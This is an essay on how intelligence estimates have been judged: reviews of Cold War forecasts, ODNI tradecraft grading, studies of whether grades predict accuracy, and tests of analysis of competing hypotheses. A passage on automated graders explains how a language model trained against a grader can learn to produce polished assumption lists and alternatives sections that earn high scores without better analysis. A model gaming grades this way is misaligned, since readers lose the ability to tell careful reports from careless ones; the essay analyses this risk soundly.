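Smith's treatment of verbal probabilities was weaker. He took "probable" to mean about 60 or 65%, and asked whether an estimate that called an event probable was 60% wrong if the event did not occur. The accuracy of such estimates can be judged only over many cases, as with hands of poker.

His best objection concerns documents that convey a judgment without stating it in any one sentence. On September 19, 1962, the agencies issued an estimate on whether the Soviet Union would put missiles in Cuba. According to Smith, the text never said that it probably would not, but anyone who read it came away with that impression. Robert Kennedy remembered it as advice given "without reservation". Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes it as a unanimous conclusion that Soviet leaders probably would not deploy the missiles.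 A scorer looking for explicit forecasts might find none. The MITRE team's readers, who judged whole documents, would handle such an estimate much better.

Smith thought the estimators had wanted to convey that the deployment was unlikely but that the government should prepare for it anyway, given the stakes. Even an explicit estimate of 20% would have scored badly once the missiles were found, and the score would not have reflected the advice to prepare, no matter how useful it was.

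Smith argued that no tally could settle anything, but still compiled a small one in reply to Senator Thomas Dodd, who had complained that the agencies kept underestimating Soviet arms. It listed important weapons and the dates by which the estimators had expected them. They forecast jet medium bombers for 1952, and the bombers appeared in 1954. They expected a defense against ballistic missiles between 1963 and 1966, and it began operating around Moscow in 1968. In 1965 they forecast that a new nuclear-powered submarine with perhaps 6 to 12 missiles would enter service in 1967 or 1968, and it arrived in 1968 with 16. Smith concluded that no important Soviet weapons system of the previous fifteen or twenty years had appeared without warning from the estimators, and that when they got a date wrong, it was usually too early.

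One forecast on his list could not yet be checked when he wrote. The estimators had said in 1965 that the Soviets could probably field missiles with several independently aimed warheads (MIRVs) between 1970 and 1975. According to Garthoff, the first became operational in 1975, just inside that range.

However, the list starts from weapons that the Soviets built, so it cannot include false alarms. Garthoff describes some, including a 1954 estimate that the Soviets would have 850 aerial tankers by 1959. They never acquired more than about 70. Smith knew that a hostile critic could draw up a different list from the same papers, and that neither list would prove anything about the estimates as a whole.

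### The estimates of 1967, five years on

In 1972 the Director of Central Intelligence, Richard Helms, asked for a review of the most important estimates of 1967, hoping that five years would be long enough to judge them. The estimates office had issued 67 estimates and more than 80 memoranda in 1967. CIA's *1967's Estimative Record* (1972) concentrates on about twenty of the estimates. It generally leaves out judgments that were minor or hard to evaluate, and concedes that the exercise was bound to be subjective.

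The review covers both of the period's great surprises, one of which was the Tet offensive, a massive attack across South Vietnam. In November 1967, two months before it began, the agencies judged that communist military strength in South Vietnam was declining. The reviewers thought this correct, but added that a short epilogue on strategy "spoiled things" by describing Hanoi as resigned to a long war of attrition. The judgment about declining strength is also open to dispute. In 1975 Sam Adams, a CIA analyst, publicly charged that higher counts of enemy forces in 1967 had been rejected for political reasons. The reviewers mentioned long arguments between the agencies over this estimate but gave no details.

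In an estimate on the Middle East dated April 13, 1967, the agencies wrote that Arab rivalries created some danger of a large war with Israel. They also wrote that the threat of great-power intervention had discouraged the use of force and that "the chances are good that it will continue to do so". War broke out in June. The reviewers conceded that the estimate hardly conveyed that a crisis was less than two months off. They attributed the war to a series of miscalculations by the Soviets, the Arabs and the Israelis, which the estimators had not foreseen.

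Other results depended on how specific a forecast was and how far ahead it looked. Broad judgments about Soviet forces and judgments about existing weapons had generally held up. Forecasts of particular future forces were sometimes exact and sometimes far off. They often underestimated numbers and expected new Soviet technology too early. The main estimate of Soviet foreign policy, which stressed Moscow's caution, looked sound for 1968 and 1969 but had not prepared readers for the more vigorous policy of the next two years or so.

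A version of the review completed a few days later ended with a more general verdict. The reviewers wrote that even if it is unfair to judge an estimate by its predictions of particular events, one can still ask whether it identified the major forces at work. By this test, they found no serious deficiencies in the estimates for 1967. They may be right, but the test is very forgiving for a year that ended a month before the Tet offensive, and the reviewers chose it after they knew what had happened.

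### Counting Soviet missiles

Forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces are the best material for a long-range review because the estimators gave numbers and dates, and the United States could later count the launchers by satellite. Garthoff, a former CIA estimator, reviewed the forecasts of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) one estimate at a time.

| Date of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
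|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 by mid-1961 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Up to 700 by mid-1963 | No more than 209 |
| June 1961 | Up to 400 by mid-1964 | 209 |
| October 1963 | 400–700 by mid-1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| October 1966 | 800–1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

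The early overestimates fed the American panic over a "missile gap". According to Garthoff, the estimators had little information and made assumptions that leaned toward the worst case, which they considered prudent. Satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviets had deployed only a handful of their bulky first model while they waited for a better one. The estimators cut their forecasts, which were then too low for most of the decade. They now assumed that Soviet leaders wanted only enough missiles to deter an attack, although the United States, which also wanted deterrence, was building more than a thousand.

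Errors were larger for years further ahead. The estimate of October 1963 was accurate for the next two years, but by 1969 the Soviets had 158 more launchers than the top of its range. The estimate of October 1965 was too low by at least 571 launchers after five years and 601 after ten. The shortfall might well have grown more in the second five years if an arms control agreement had not frozen the number of launchers in 1972. CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* also found that forecasts in the 1960s were better for the near term than for later years, and that they were generally too low. It attributes the errors to a failure to see how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the United States.

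These published ranges were also compromises among agencies. The Air Force, which would have had the job of matching a large Soviet missile force, forecast up to 1,450 launchers by mid-1966. The Soviets reached that number in 1971. Army and Navy intelligence gave much lower figures during the missile gap and came closer to the truth. But in 1964 the Air Force dissented with a forecast higher than the other agencies', 600 to 900 launchers for 1970, and even that was far too low.

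The first formal review of this record is *The Track Record in Strategic Estimating*, which Robert Hewitt, John Ashton and John Milligan completed in February 1976. Haines and Leggett (2001) reprint its conclusions in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Union, 1947-1991*. The reviewers found that the agencies were good at working out what a new weapon was for once the Soviets had begun to test it, usually well before it entered service. In one exception, analysts put the range of a submarine missile at about 3,100 nautical miles until the Soviets fired it 4,200. Forecasts of how many weapons the Soviets would eventually deploy had been much worse. In the 1960s the estimators gave too much weight to the obstacles to catching up with the United States and did not convey how determined the Soviets were. At the same time, they expected missile defenses to spread well beyond Moscow, which never happened.

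Hewitt and his colleagues saw no recent problems in forecasting the size of Soviet forces. They gave two reasons, neither of which has much to do with foresight. The arms control agreement had capped launchers, and in 1970 the estimators had replaced their single range with several possible forces, each based on different assumptions. Garthoff notes that the forces in the 1970 estimate ran from 1,350 launchers to 2,100, a spread "so broad as to be of little use". The spread did contain the right answer, but that is much easier to achieve with such a wide range.

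Later in 1976 an outside panel also reviewed the estimates' track record on Soviet objectives, in some cases back to the early 1960s. The CIA's director, George Bush, had agreed to let this group of skeptics, known as Team B, see the secret data and write a rival estimate. Extracts from it appear in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025). Team B argued that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimators believed. It had a point about the 1960s, but its own forecasts did badly. Garthoff reports that it expected 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, when the Soviets had 235, and a mobile missile defense that they never fielded. It also saw no sign that the economy was restraining Soviet strategic forces, although Moscow had just cut the growth of its military spending. Garthoff is not neutral in this quarrel, but those numbers are hard to dispute. Outside reviewers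 can be just as wrong as the estimators, especially if they start with a view about the direction of the errors.

### The CIA's evaluation of 1989

By April 1989, when the CIA evaluated its forecasts again, the errors had changed direction a second time. The evaluation, which Haines and Leggett also reprint, found that the agencies had forecast the number of launchers accurately through the 1970s, thanks to the treaty limits, but had greatly overestimated how fast the Soviets would replace their missiles, submarines and bombers. In 1975 they forecast that the Soviets would replace over 90% of these within ten years, but the true figure was under 60%. Every estimate from 1974 through 1986 made this error, in its low projections as well as its high ones. The 1985 estimate forecast that virtually the whole ICBM force would be replaced within a decade, but more than a third of the way through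 that period, about 10% of the force was new.

Of 17 weapons that the agencies had expected to enter service since 1970, ten arrived later than forecast, six arrived on time and one arrived early. If the agencies had been equally likely to miss in either direction, at least ten of the eleven misses would fall on the early-forecast side only about 0.6% of the time:

$$\frac{\binom{11}{10}+\binom{11}{11}}{2^{11}} = \frac{12}{2048} \approx 0.006$$

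This overstates the case somewhat, since several of the forecasts shared the same analysts and assumptions, but luck is still an unlikely explanation. The evaluators thought that the agencies had misunderstood what the Soviet military wanted, and that arms control limits and technical trouble had slowed some programs. They also found that analysts had used the rapid buildup of the late 1960s as a guide to future deployment rates. The agencies had greatly underestimated that buildup, and the lesson they drew from it led them to overestimate later deployments, which never came near the same pace.

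Correcting forecasts by formula can therefore make them worse. The Canadian analysts' underconfidence was consistent enough for a correction to work on paper. But adjusting the American missile forecasts of 1963–69 for the errors of 1957–61 would have made them less accurate, and so would adjusting the forecasts of new weapons after 1974 for the errors of 1963–69.

The evaluators also found that estimates in the mid-1970s got the total number of Soviet nuclear warheads about right only because two errors roughly canceled out. The agencies had forecast half as many warheads per submarine missile as the Soviets deployed, and had expected new missiles with multiple warheads to arrive much faster than they did. A scorer who saw only the totals would have given the estimators full marks. People who knew how the forecast was put together were needed to see that it was right by accident, which is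 probably the best argument for letting authors help review their own work. Smith had similarly admitted that some highly praised estimates gave him little satisfaction because they were too easy or merely lucky.

The evaluators proposed that each annual estimate review the record of all projections from the previous ten years. Comparing this year's forecast only with last year's hides a persistent error, because each small adjustment looks reasonable. Less than three years before the Soviet Union dissolved, they also urged analysts to consider sudden breaks in Soviet politics and economics.

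### Looking fifteen years ahead and more

Few official forecasts look further ahead than *Global Trends*, an unclassified series of reports that describe the world fifteen or twenty years on. The National Intelligence Council began the series in 1997 and came to publish it about every four years. The 1997 edition predicted that by 2010 North Korea would be transformed and military tension on the peninsula would have ended. Michael Horowitz and Philip Tetlock reviewed the series in *Foreign Policy* in 2012 and urged the council to attach explicit probabilities to its forecasts so that people could learn from the results. The most recent edition, published in 2021, looks to 2040. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard's office halted the next one and closed the group that wrote the series, accusing the draft's writers of pursuing a political agenda.

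### Events that no estimate mentioned

These reviews covered Berlin, Korea and the Eastern European upheavals of 1956 only because the reviewers remembered them. Extracting forecasts from old papers, as the Canadian and MITRE researchers did, would not have identified them. To find omissions, someone has to list important events first and then look for what the agencies had written beforehand. Ideally, that person has not read the estimates, since someone who wrote them will more easily recall the events that the office predicted.

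If a review counted only omissions, an office could score well by mentioning everything. Smith observed that calling something "possible" doesn't judge its probability and only hints that it is worth bearing in mind. An agency that listed fifty possible crises a year would rarely miss one, but its readers would not know which to prepare for. A fair review therefore also has to count the dangers the agency raised that did not happen, and to do this the reviewer must return to the old papers and decide how strongly each warning was meant.

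The argument over the Soviet collapse shows how hard it can be to agree even on whether there was an omission. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, one of the CIA's sharpest critics, charged that it had overestimated Soviet strength and failed to predict the country's collapse. MacEachin, who had once directed the office that did much of the work, defended the record in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union*. Haines and Leggett set out both sides. The defenders point out that the agency warned of a weakening economy through the 1980s and later of Gorbachev's impending failure. Both sides can quote real documents, because a country can be in serious decline for decades without dissolving. There would be much less to argue about if the estimators of the mid-1980s had written down a probability that the Soviet Union would still exist in 1992.

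## Grading reports on their reasoning and sourcing

Checking whether estimates were accurate means waiting for events, often for years. Graders can judge a report's reasoning and sourcing as soon as it is complete, and American agencies now do this every year. Graders could judge an AI system's report in the same way. But the grades are of little use unless graders agree with one another and the reports they grade highly turn out to be more accurate.

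### Where the standards came from

Inquiries into the attacks of September 2001 and the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons led Congress to demand better analysis. A December 2004 law gave the Director of National Intelligence 180 days to put someone in charge of ensuring that finished reports "employ the standards of proper analytic tradecraft", in the words of the U.S. Code. In 2007 ODNI set out those standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The current version is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), with minor later amendments.

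In *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026), Marchio traces the criteria to the Product Review Division, a small unit that evaluated the agencies' reports from 1974 to 1976. Its deputy chief wrote that its staff were unwelcome in some quarters. The agencies never approved its charter, and it lasted about 20 months. Marchio, who led a rewrite of ICD 203 in 2014, thinks the division might have achieved more with the legal backing that ODNI's graders have had since 2004.

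ICD 203 contains nine tradecraft standards.

| Standard | What the report should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources | Describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methods |
| 2. Uncertainty | Give the likelihood of major judgments and the analyst's confidence in their basis, and explain both |
| 3. Distinctions | Separate intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgments |
| 4. Alternatives | Identify and assess other plausible explanations or outcomes |
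| 5. Relevance | Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it |
| 6. Argument | Put the main message first, support each judgment, and acknowledge contrary information |
| 7. Consistency | Explain how its judgments differ from earlier ones |
| 8. Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgments possible, as clearly as possible |
| 9. Visuals | Use charts, maps and tables where they help |

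Some requirements are specific. For standard 2, analysts must use the official seven-step scale of probability words, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "almost certain" means 95–99%. They must not put a level of confidence and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Other requirements, such as the rule that "coherent reasoning" should support every judgment, leave much to the grader's discretion.

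### How the grading works

Each year a group in ODNI called Analytic Integrity and Standards draws a random sample of reports from across the agencies. Two graders separately score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on each standard. They then discuss their scores until they agree, and a third grader reviews the result. *The ODNI Rating Scale* (van Gelder, 2019) describes the unpublished 26-page guide the graders use. Graders also write comments to explain their scores, and the scores go into a database. ODNI says it evaluates hundreds of reports, and it summarizes the findings for Congress.

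Each agency also has to run its own program. The Defense Intelligence Agency has had a Product Evaluation Board since about 2008, and Riehle describes how it works. Every six months the board picks reports at random and gives each to two analysts from outside the division that wrote it. They usually haven't seen the report before and may know little about its subject. They score it separately on the same scale, settle their differences and explain each score. The agency encourages all its analysts to serve as graders at least once, which probably teaches them the standards better than a lecture would. It publishes the scores internally only in aggregate, to show where training is weak, and not as marks for individual analysts.

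Such programs depend on someone supporting them. In 2011 Riehle took over responsibility for counterintelligence analysis in the Defense Department and found a grading process that nobody took seriously. He rebuilt it on the Defense Intelligence Agency's model, with training for the graders, but the new process did not last long after he left.

### Whether anyone grades accuracy

Standard 8 covers accuracy, but most of its text concerns what analysts can do while writing. They should not avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong, and should state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. On the day a report comes out, a grader can check whether its judgments are clear but not whether they are correct.

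Riehle says this is why ODNI's graders normally skip the standard. The agencies had reason to be wary, because when officials kept a running score of one year's political forecasts in the 1970s, half the events never resolved. Yet by 2016 ODNI was systematically evaluating the accuracy of key judgments in its annual review, which seems to contradict Riehle's account.

The two accounts can be reconciled. For standard 8, the guide that van Gelder describes has graders label judgments "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned" instead of giving a score from 0 to 3. These labels appear to describe how a judgment is worded, and therefore whether anyone could test it later. The 2016 evaluation that included naval intelligence fits this reading. It classed nearly half of the judgments as unclear, and these were probably too vague to test. Its accuracy figures came from a separate exercise that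 did not affect the other grades.

It is unclear how regularly ODNI does that separate exercise. In 2016 it was part of the annual review, but in 2025 Riehle described it as something the office has done on request. The practice may have lapsed in between. Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, has said that his agency also tracks how well its judgments hold up, and that the results look more like fielding percentages in baseball than batting averages. Fielding percentages are usually above 95%, but Abbot Smith would have asked how many of the judgments were easy. In any case, a report's ordinary grade doesn't measure whether its forecasts came true.

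### Whether graders agree

If two teams give the same report very different grades, the grades mean little. *Better Together* (2019), by Marcoci and colleagues, tested how closely graders agree. The study came from SWARM, a research project to which van Gelder also belonged. Agreement was poor between individuals using the official scale, but became acceptable when the researchers combined the scores of three people who had worked independently.

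A standard formula shows why three raters do so much better than one. Call the reliability of one rater's scores $r$, meaning the share of the variation in them that reflects real differences between reports. The reliability of an average of $k$ independent raters is then

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ were 0.4, for example, the average of three raters' scores would have a reliability of $1.2/1.8 = 0.67$. Nine raters would bring it to 0.86, and each further rater adds less than the one before.

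ODNI also uses three people, but they do not grade independently. The first two talk until they agree, so one persuasive grader can determine both scores, and the third starts from their result. Discussion can catch plain mistakes, so the official process may still be reliable, but the SWARM result does not show that it is. Training graders to apply the scale in the same way probably helps too, and ODNI offers it. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman* (Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, 2019) found that evaluations could vary widely and recommended such training.

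### What the grades measure

Averaging removes only the errors that graders do not share. If all three are impressed by the same superficial features, they will agree closely and all be wrong. The raters in the SWARM study raised this problem. To grade standard 3 properly, a rater has to work out what the analyst is assuming, which can be hard. A tired rater may resort to what van Gelder calls "box-ticking", just checking that the report labels some sentences as assumptions and giving more points for more of them.

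Josh Kerbel, writing for the National Intelligence University in 2017, worried less about the graders than about the analysts. He worried that if the standards become the whole definition of quality, analysts will write to meet them. Kerbel thinks today's problems require creative thinking, which often involves breaking rules. But creativity is hard to grade, and a reader who cannot check an original argument has good reason to want its sources and assumptions set out.

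Thorburn, van Gelder and colleagues go further and conclude that ratings on the ODNI scale are not a valid measure of analytic rigor. They define rigor as a combination of logicality, objectivity, thoroughness, stringency and acuity, and think that nobody yet has a good measure of it. By contrast, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman found that grades on the ODNI scale broadly agreed with assessments that members of their own team made using a different method. This is mildly reassuring, but it shows only that two groups of readers rated the same reports highly.

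Adding the scores together can also rank a badly reasoned report above a more useful one. ODNI's guide does not tell graders to add up the scores, but managers like single numbers, and researchers routinely calculate totals. With eight scored standards, the maximum is 24. A report that is excellent in every respect except its logic, which is poor, gets 21. A report that is good in every respect gets 16, although it would serve most readers better. Multiplying the scores would give the illogical report zero, but it would do the same to an otherwise excellent report that lacked a map it needed. Van Gelder prefers Mark Burgman's idea of setting minimum requirements. For example, a report could count as excellent overall only if its logic was excellent and everything else was at least good.

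### Whether better-graded reports are more accurate

In 2010 Robert Cardillo, then in charge of analysis at the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that the grades given to the agency's reports were steadily improving. Riehle asks whether the reports were also more successful. The grades alone don't show whether they were, because analysts may have become better at forecasting or only at meeting the standards.

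In the most direct test, *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, Manger and van der Weide (2025) studied reports that trainee analysts in the Dutch armed forces wrote during a four-week course. The trainees worked from open sources on real security questions, first in small groups and then alone. Of the 248 reports in the archive, 105 contained a forecast that gave a probability and whose outcome the researchers could check. Most of the others were purely descriptive.

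Two raters graded the reports on seven of the nine standards, for a maximum of 21 points. They left out visuals and consistency with earlier judgments because the reports had no visuals and there were no earlier judgments. For standard 8, they graded whether a judgment described the key factors that would point to the event, and they measured accuracy separately. After practicing on 15 reports, they graded ten more independently and agreed well (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They then divided up the rest, so most reports had only one grader. To measure accuracy, the researchers converted the trainees' probability words to numbers and searched news archives for the outcomes.

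The average grade was 8.2. Reports with higher grades tended to have lower (better) Brier scores, but the correlation was only −0.36. Squaring the correlation shows that grades account for roughly 13% of the variation in how the reports ranked on accuracy.

The link between grades and accuracy looks stronger if forecasts count simply as right or wrong. In 80 reports the forecast was above or below 50%, and about four in five of these were right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong forecast, the right one comes from the better-graded report about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. The other 25 reports gave a 50% chance. Their grades were lower than those of the reports with correct forecasts, and only 28% of the events they covered happened, so many of the trainees who wrote them seem to have been avoiding a judgment rather than describing events that were equally likely to happen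 or not.

This is useful evidence that the grades contain some information, but fewer than 20 forecasts were wrong, so the 75% figure is imprecise. The raters worked after the forecast deadlines had passed and may have known some of the outcomes, and a forecast that came true can seem better reasoned than it was. Part of the result may also come from a single year, 2021, when the average grade fell to 6.65 and 45% of the forecasts failed. Manger and van der Weide attribute the failures mainly to unusually uncertain events. If they are right, part of the overall correlation comes from low grades happening to coincide with hard questions. But they also found that grades were no lower for forecasts they classed as difficult, which counts somewhat against this.

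Four of the seven individual standards had no significant correlation with the Brier score: sources, distinctions, alternatives and relevance. This is more troubling, because they include much of what people usually mean by careful analysis. The finding on sources is weak because nearly all the reports did badly on that standard, which left too little good sourcing to test whether it helps. Many reports misrepresented their sources or cited references that the raters could not trace. The finding on alternatives doesn't have this weakness, since those grades ran from poor to excellent. Manger and van der Weide suggest that considering other explanations may not help an analyst settle on a probability. It could still help the reader, who learns what else might happen.

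The trainees were also not very good forecasters. Their average Brier score was 0.185, about what they would have scored by always giving the base rate, while the Canadian analysts scored 0.074. Grades might predict accuracy better or worse among experienced professionals. Even a strong correlation between grades and accuracy would not show whether following the standards improves forecasts or whether able analysts do well on both. To find out, an agency would have to randomly assign some analysts to follow the standards and compare their forecasts with those of the rest.

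### Automated graders

Human grading is slow. Van Gelder points out that to grade a report's analysis of alternatives properly, a rater has to work out what the alternatives are and how likely each one is, which can take as much thought as writing the report. ODNI can therefore grade only a sample of reports, and an AI system could produce more in a day than ODNI's graders read in a year.

In 2023 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies, invited proposals for a program called REASON. The program aims to build software that reads an analyst's draft, suggests relevant evidence the analyst has missed, and points out strengths and weaknesses in the reasoning. As with a grammar checker, the analyst decides which comments to accept. The software's mistakes do less harm than a grader's because an analyst can ignore a bad comment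 but may never learn why a report got a bad score.

Language models can also assign the scores. A model does not get tired, and it can grade every report instead of a sample. But three copies of one model are not independent raters, and averaging their scores will not remove a preference they share. Agreement with human graders is also a weak test, because a model that has learned to tick boxes as people do would pass it. Researchers could test the model better by planting faults in sound reports and checking whether the scores fall. For example, they could replace the key source with one that does not support the judgment and leave the wording alone. They could also compare the model's scores with how forecasts turned out, as long as the model had no information about the outcomes.

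The harder problem arises when the author is also a model and its developer trains it to score well. A grade is informative partly because the things it rewards take effort. Suppose that half of all human analysts are careful, and that 80% of the careful ones write a good section on alternatives, but only 20% of the careless ones do. A reader who sees such a section can then infer that the chance the author was careful is

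$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Now suppose every model learns in training to write a section that looks just as good, whether or not the alternatives affected its conclusion. The reader's estimate falls back to 50%. The grades have gone up, but the reader can no longer use them to tell a careful report from a careless one.

This can happen without any intent to deceive. The developer generates many reports, has a grader score them, and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. If the grader rewards a list of assumptions, training can usually produce a plausible list more easily than it can improve the analysis behind it. Human analysts can also write to satisfy the standards, as Kerbel feared, but they have limited time and many other habits, while training can push a model toward the same standards over thousands of rounds. The Dutch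 correlation came from people whose reports nobody had optimized for this scale, so it is a poor guide to how well the grades would predict such a model's accuracy.

Low grades are more reliable than high ones. A report that cites a source for something the source does not contain is defective, regardless of how its author learned to write. The Dutch raters marked sourcing as poor whenever they found such a misrepresentation, which they could do only by comparing the report with the original. Such checks are much harder to pass with wording alone.

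## Structured analytic techniques and whether they improve accuracy

Graders see a report only after its author has reached a conclusion. To improve the thinking that leads to the conclusion, agencies teach structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for working through a problem. The idea is that many intelligence failures come from known weaknesses in human thinking and a good procedure can offset them.

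| Technique | What analysts do | What it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Key assumptions check | List the assumptions behind a judgment and ask what follows if each is wrong | Relying on a belief that nobody has examined |
| Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) | Test every plausible explanation against the same evidence | Confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes |
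| Devil's advocacy | Have someone argue against the prevailing view | Groupthink, in which a group's wish to agree drives out other views |
| Competing teams | Have two groups argue for rival conclusions | A compromise text that hides real disagreement |
| Scenarios | Describe several ways events could go and what would drive each | Assuming that present trends will continue |

American agencies used structured analytic techniques much more after the mistaken 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons. But they made little effort to find out whether the techniques improved analysis, according to Artner, Girven and Bruce (2017) in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a RAND Corporation report.

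### Analysis of competing hypotheses, step by step

Researchers have tested ACH more than any other technique. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed it and set out its eight steps in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. He thought that most analysts pick the answer that seems most likely and stop looking if they find that the evidence supports it, overlooking that the same evidence often supports other answers just as well.

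1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from analysts who see the problem differently. Keep any that nobody has disproved. Deception often belongs on the list, because a well-run deception leaves little evidence.
2. List the evidence and arguments. Include the analyst's own assumptions, and anything that one would expect to see but hasn't.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each hypothesis.
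4. Reword the hypotheses if necessary, and drop evidence that does not help to tell them apart. A fever shows a doctor that a patient is ill, but not which illness it is. Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it changes the relative likelihood of the hypotheses.
5. Work down each column and try to reject the hypothesis. The one with the fewest minuses is probably the most likely.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few most important items were wrong, misleading or planted.
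7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
8. Name future events that would suggest the conclusion is wrong.

Heuer gives little weight to the pluses because anyone can list plenty of evidence that fits a reasonable hypothesis. He also warns that counting the minuses ranks the hypotheses only roughly, since some evidence matters more, and that the analyst has to make the decision. He tells analysts who disagree with the matrix to add whatever factor is missing. This is sensible when the factor is real, but it also lets analysts keep adding factors until the matrix supports their original view.

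### What counting leaves out

Suppose a country has moved troops to its neighbor's border, and analysts want to know whether it is holding an exercise, applying pressure to win concessions, or preparing to invade. Heuer suggests that analysts who want more precision estimate how likely they would be to see each piece of evidence if a given hypothesis were true. The percentages in this invented example are estimates of that kind, and anything below 50% gets a minus.

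| Evidence | Exercise | Pressure | Invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| More troops near the border | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Field hospitals arrive with blood supplies | 5% (−) | 15% (−) | 80% |
| No call-up of reservists | 80% | 70% | 40% (−) |
| State television is not preparing the public for war | 80% | 70% | 40% (−) |
| The government announces when the troops will leave | 70% | 40% (−) | 40% (−) |
| **Minuses** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
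| **Probability by Bayes' rule (rounded)** | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Counting minuses makes an exercise the most likely explanation and an invasion the least likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, puts them in the opposite order. If the three hypotheses start out equally likely, the rule multiplies the percentages in each column and divides by the total for all three columns. For an invasion, the product is $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.046$, and the probability is

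$$\frac{0.046}{0.020 + 0.026 + 0.046} = 0.50$$

The two methods disagree because of the field hospitals, which are sixteen times as likely before an invasion as during an exercise. The three minuses against an invasion are all weak. They favor an exercise by factors of 2, 2 and 1.75, which multiply to 7, less than the 16 favoring an invasion. Recent versions of ACH allow a double minus for strongly inconsistent evidence, but this helps only a little. If the hospitals counted double against both an exercise and pressure, an exercise would still lead, with 2 minuses to 3 for each of the others.

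ACH also gives no guidance on base rates. If 80% of such buildups are exercises, 15% are meant to apply pressure and 5% lead to invasions, Bayes' rule gives 72%, 18% and 10%. Counting minuses now produces the right order, but only by luck, because the count doesn't depend on the base rates. It also doesn't show that the evidence has doubled the chance of an invasion, which a government might well want to know.

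Bayes' rule also has problems, because the percentages are guesses and multiplying them assumes that the items of evidence are independent under each hypothesis. A government that wanted to hide an invasion might leave its reservists at home, keep television quiet and announce a false departure date as part of one plan. An analyst using either method would then count a single decision three times.

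### The British trial

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports the most direct test of ACH. The researchers randomly divided 50 analysts who were training at a British intelligence organization, and had worked in the field for about 14 months on average, into two equal groups. One group had a half-day of ACH training and then used the technique on a test problem. The other group could use any method and was trained afterwards.

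The analysts had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%). They also had twelve facts about the man, such as the languages he spoke, and knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe. By Bayes' rule, the most likely tribe was the one with 30% of the population. The evidence raised its probability to 46%.

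| | Taught ACH | Not taught ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which facts were diagnostic | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Applied their scoring rule consistently | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

Some totals are smaller because the researchers could not judge every analyst's working.

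ACH made almost no difference to how many analysts chose the right tribe, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. But the groups were small, and the results are compatible with ACH raising the success rate by nearly 30 percentage points or lowering it by about 24, so they cannot rule out a useful benefit.

The trial also tested ACH as analysts use it, which is not quite as Heuer designed it. Only 5 of the 25 analysts in the ACH group relied solely on inconsistent evidence, as they had been trained to do. Most of the others combined the evidence for and against each tribe, which is arguably better. Of the untrained analysts, 14 drew a matrix with the same layout as Heuer's without being prompted.

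After the task, the analysts gave a probability for each of the four tribes. These should have added up to 100%, but the total averaged 154% among the untrained analysts and 177% among those who used ACH. Yet when the same people gave the probabilities that the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, with two tribes on each side, their answers added up to nearly 100%. People tend to give a possibility more total probability when it is split into parts, which is a problem for techniques that ask analysts to list more possibilities.

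The probabilities from the ACH group were off by 26 percentage points on average, against 21 for the untrained group, although chance could explain this difference. Simple arithmetic helped much more than the technique. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15, and then averaging the probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Most of the benefit of averaging came from combining three analysts.

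These improvements are less impressive than they look. Someone who ignored all twelve facts and repeated the population shares would have been off by 9.5 points, about the same as the adjusted average of 50 analysts' answers. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by about as much as averaging the analysts' answers, because averages of scattered numbers move toward the middle. But averaging the analysts' answers also put the tribes in a more accurate order, which averaging random numbers did not, so the answers contained some real information.

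One part of ACH seemed to work. The ACH group's ratings of how useful each fact was for identifying the tribe had a correlation of 0.68 with the facts' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 for the untrained group. Going through the evidence one item at a time apparently taught the analysts which facts mattered. But within the ACH group, those who rated the facts well were no more accurate about the tribe than those who rated them poorly. Reducing each fact to a few coarse marks may have discarded what they had learned.

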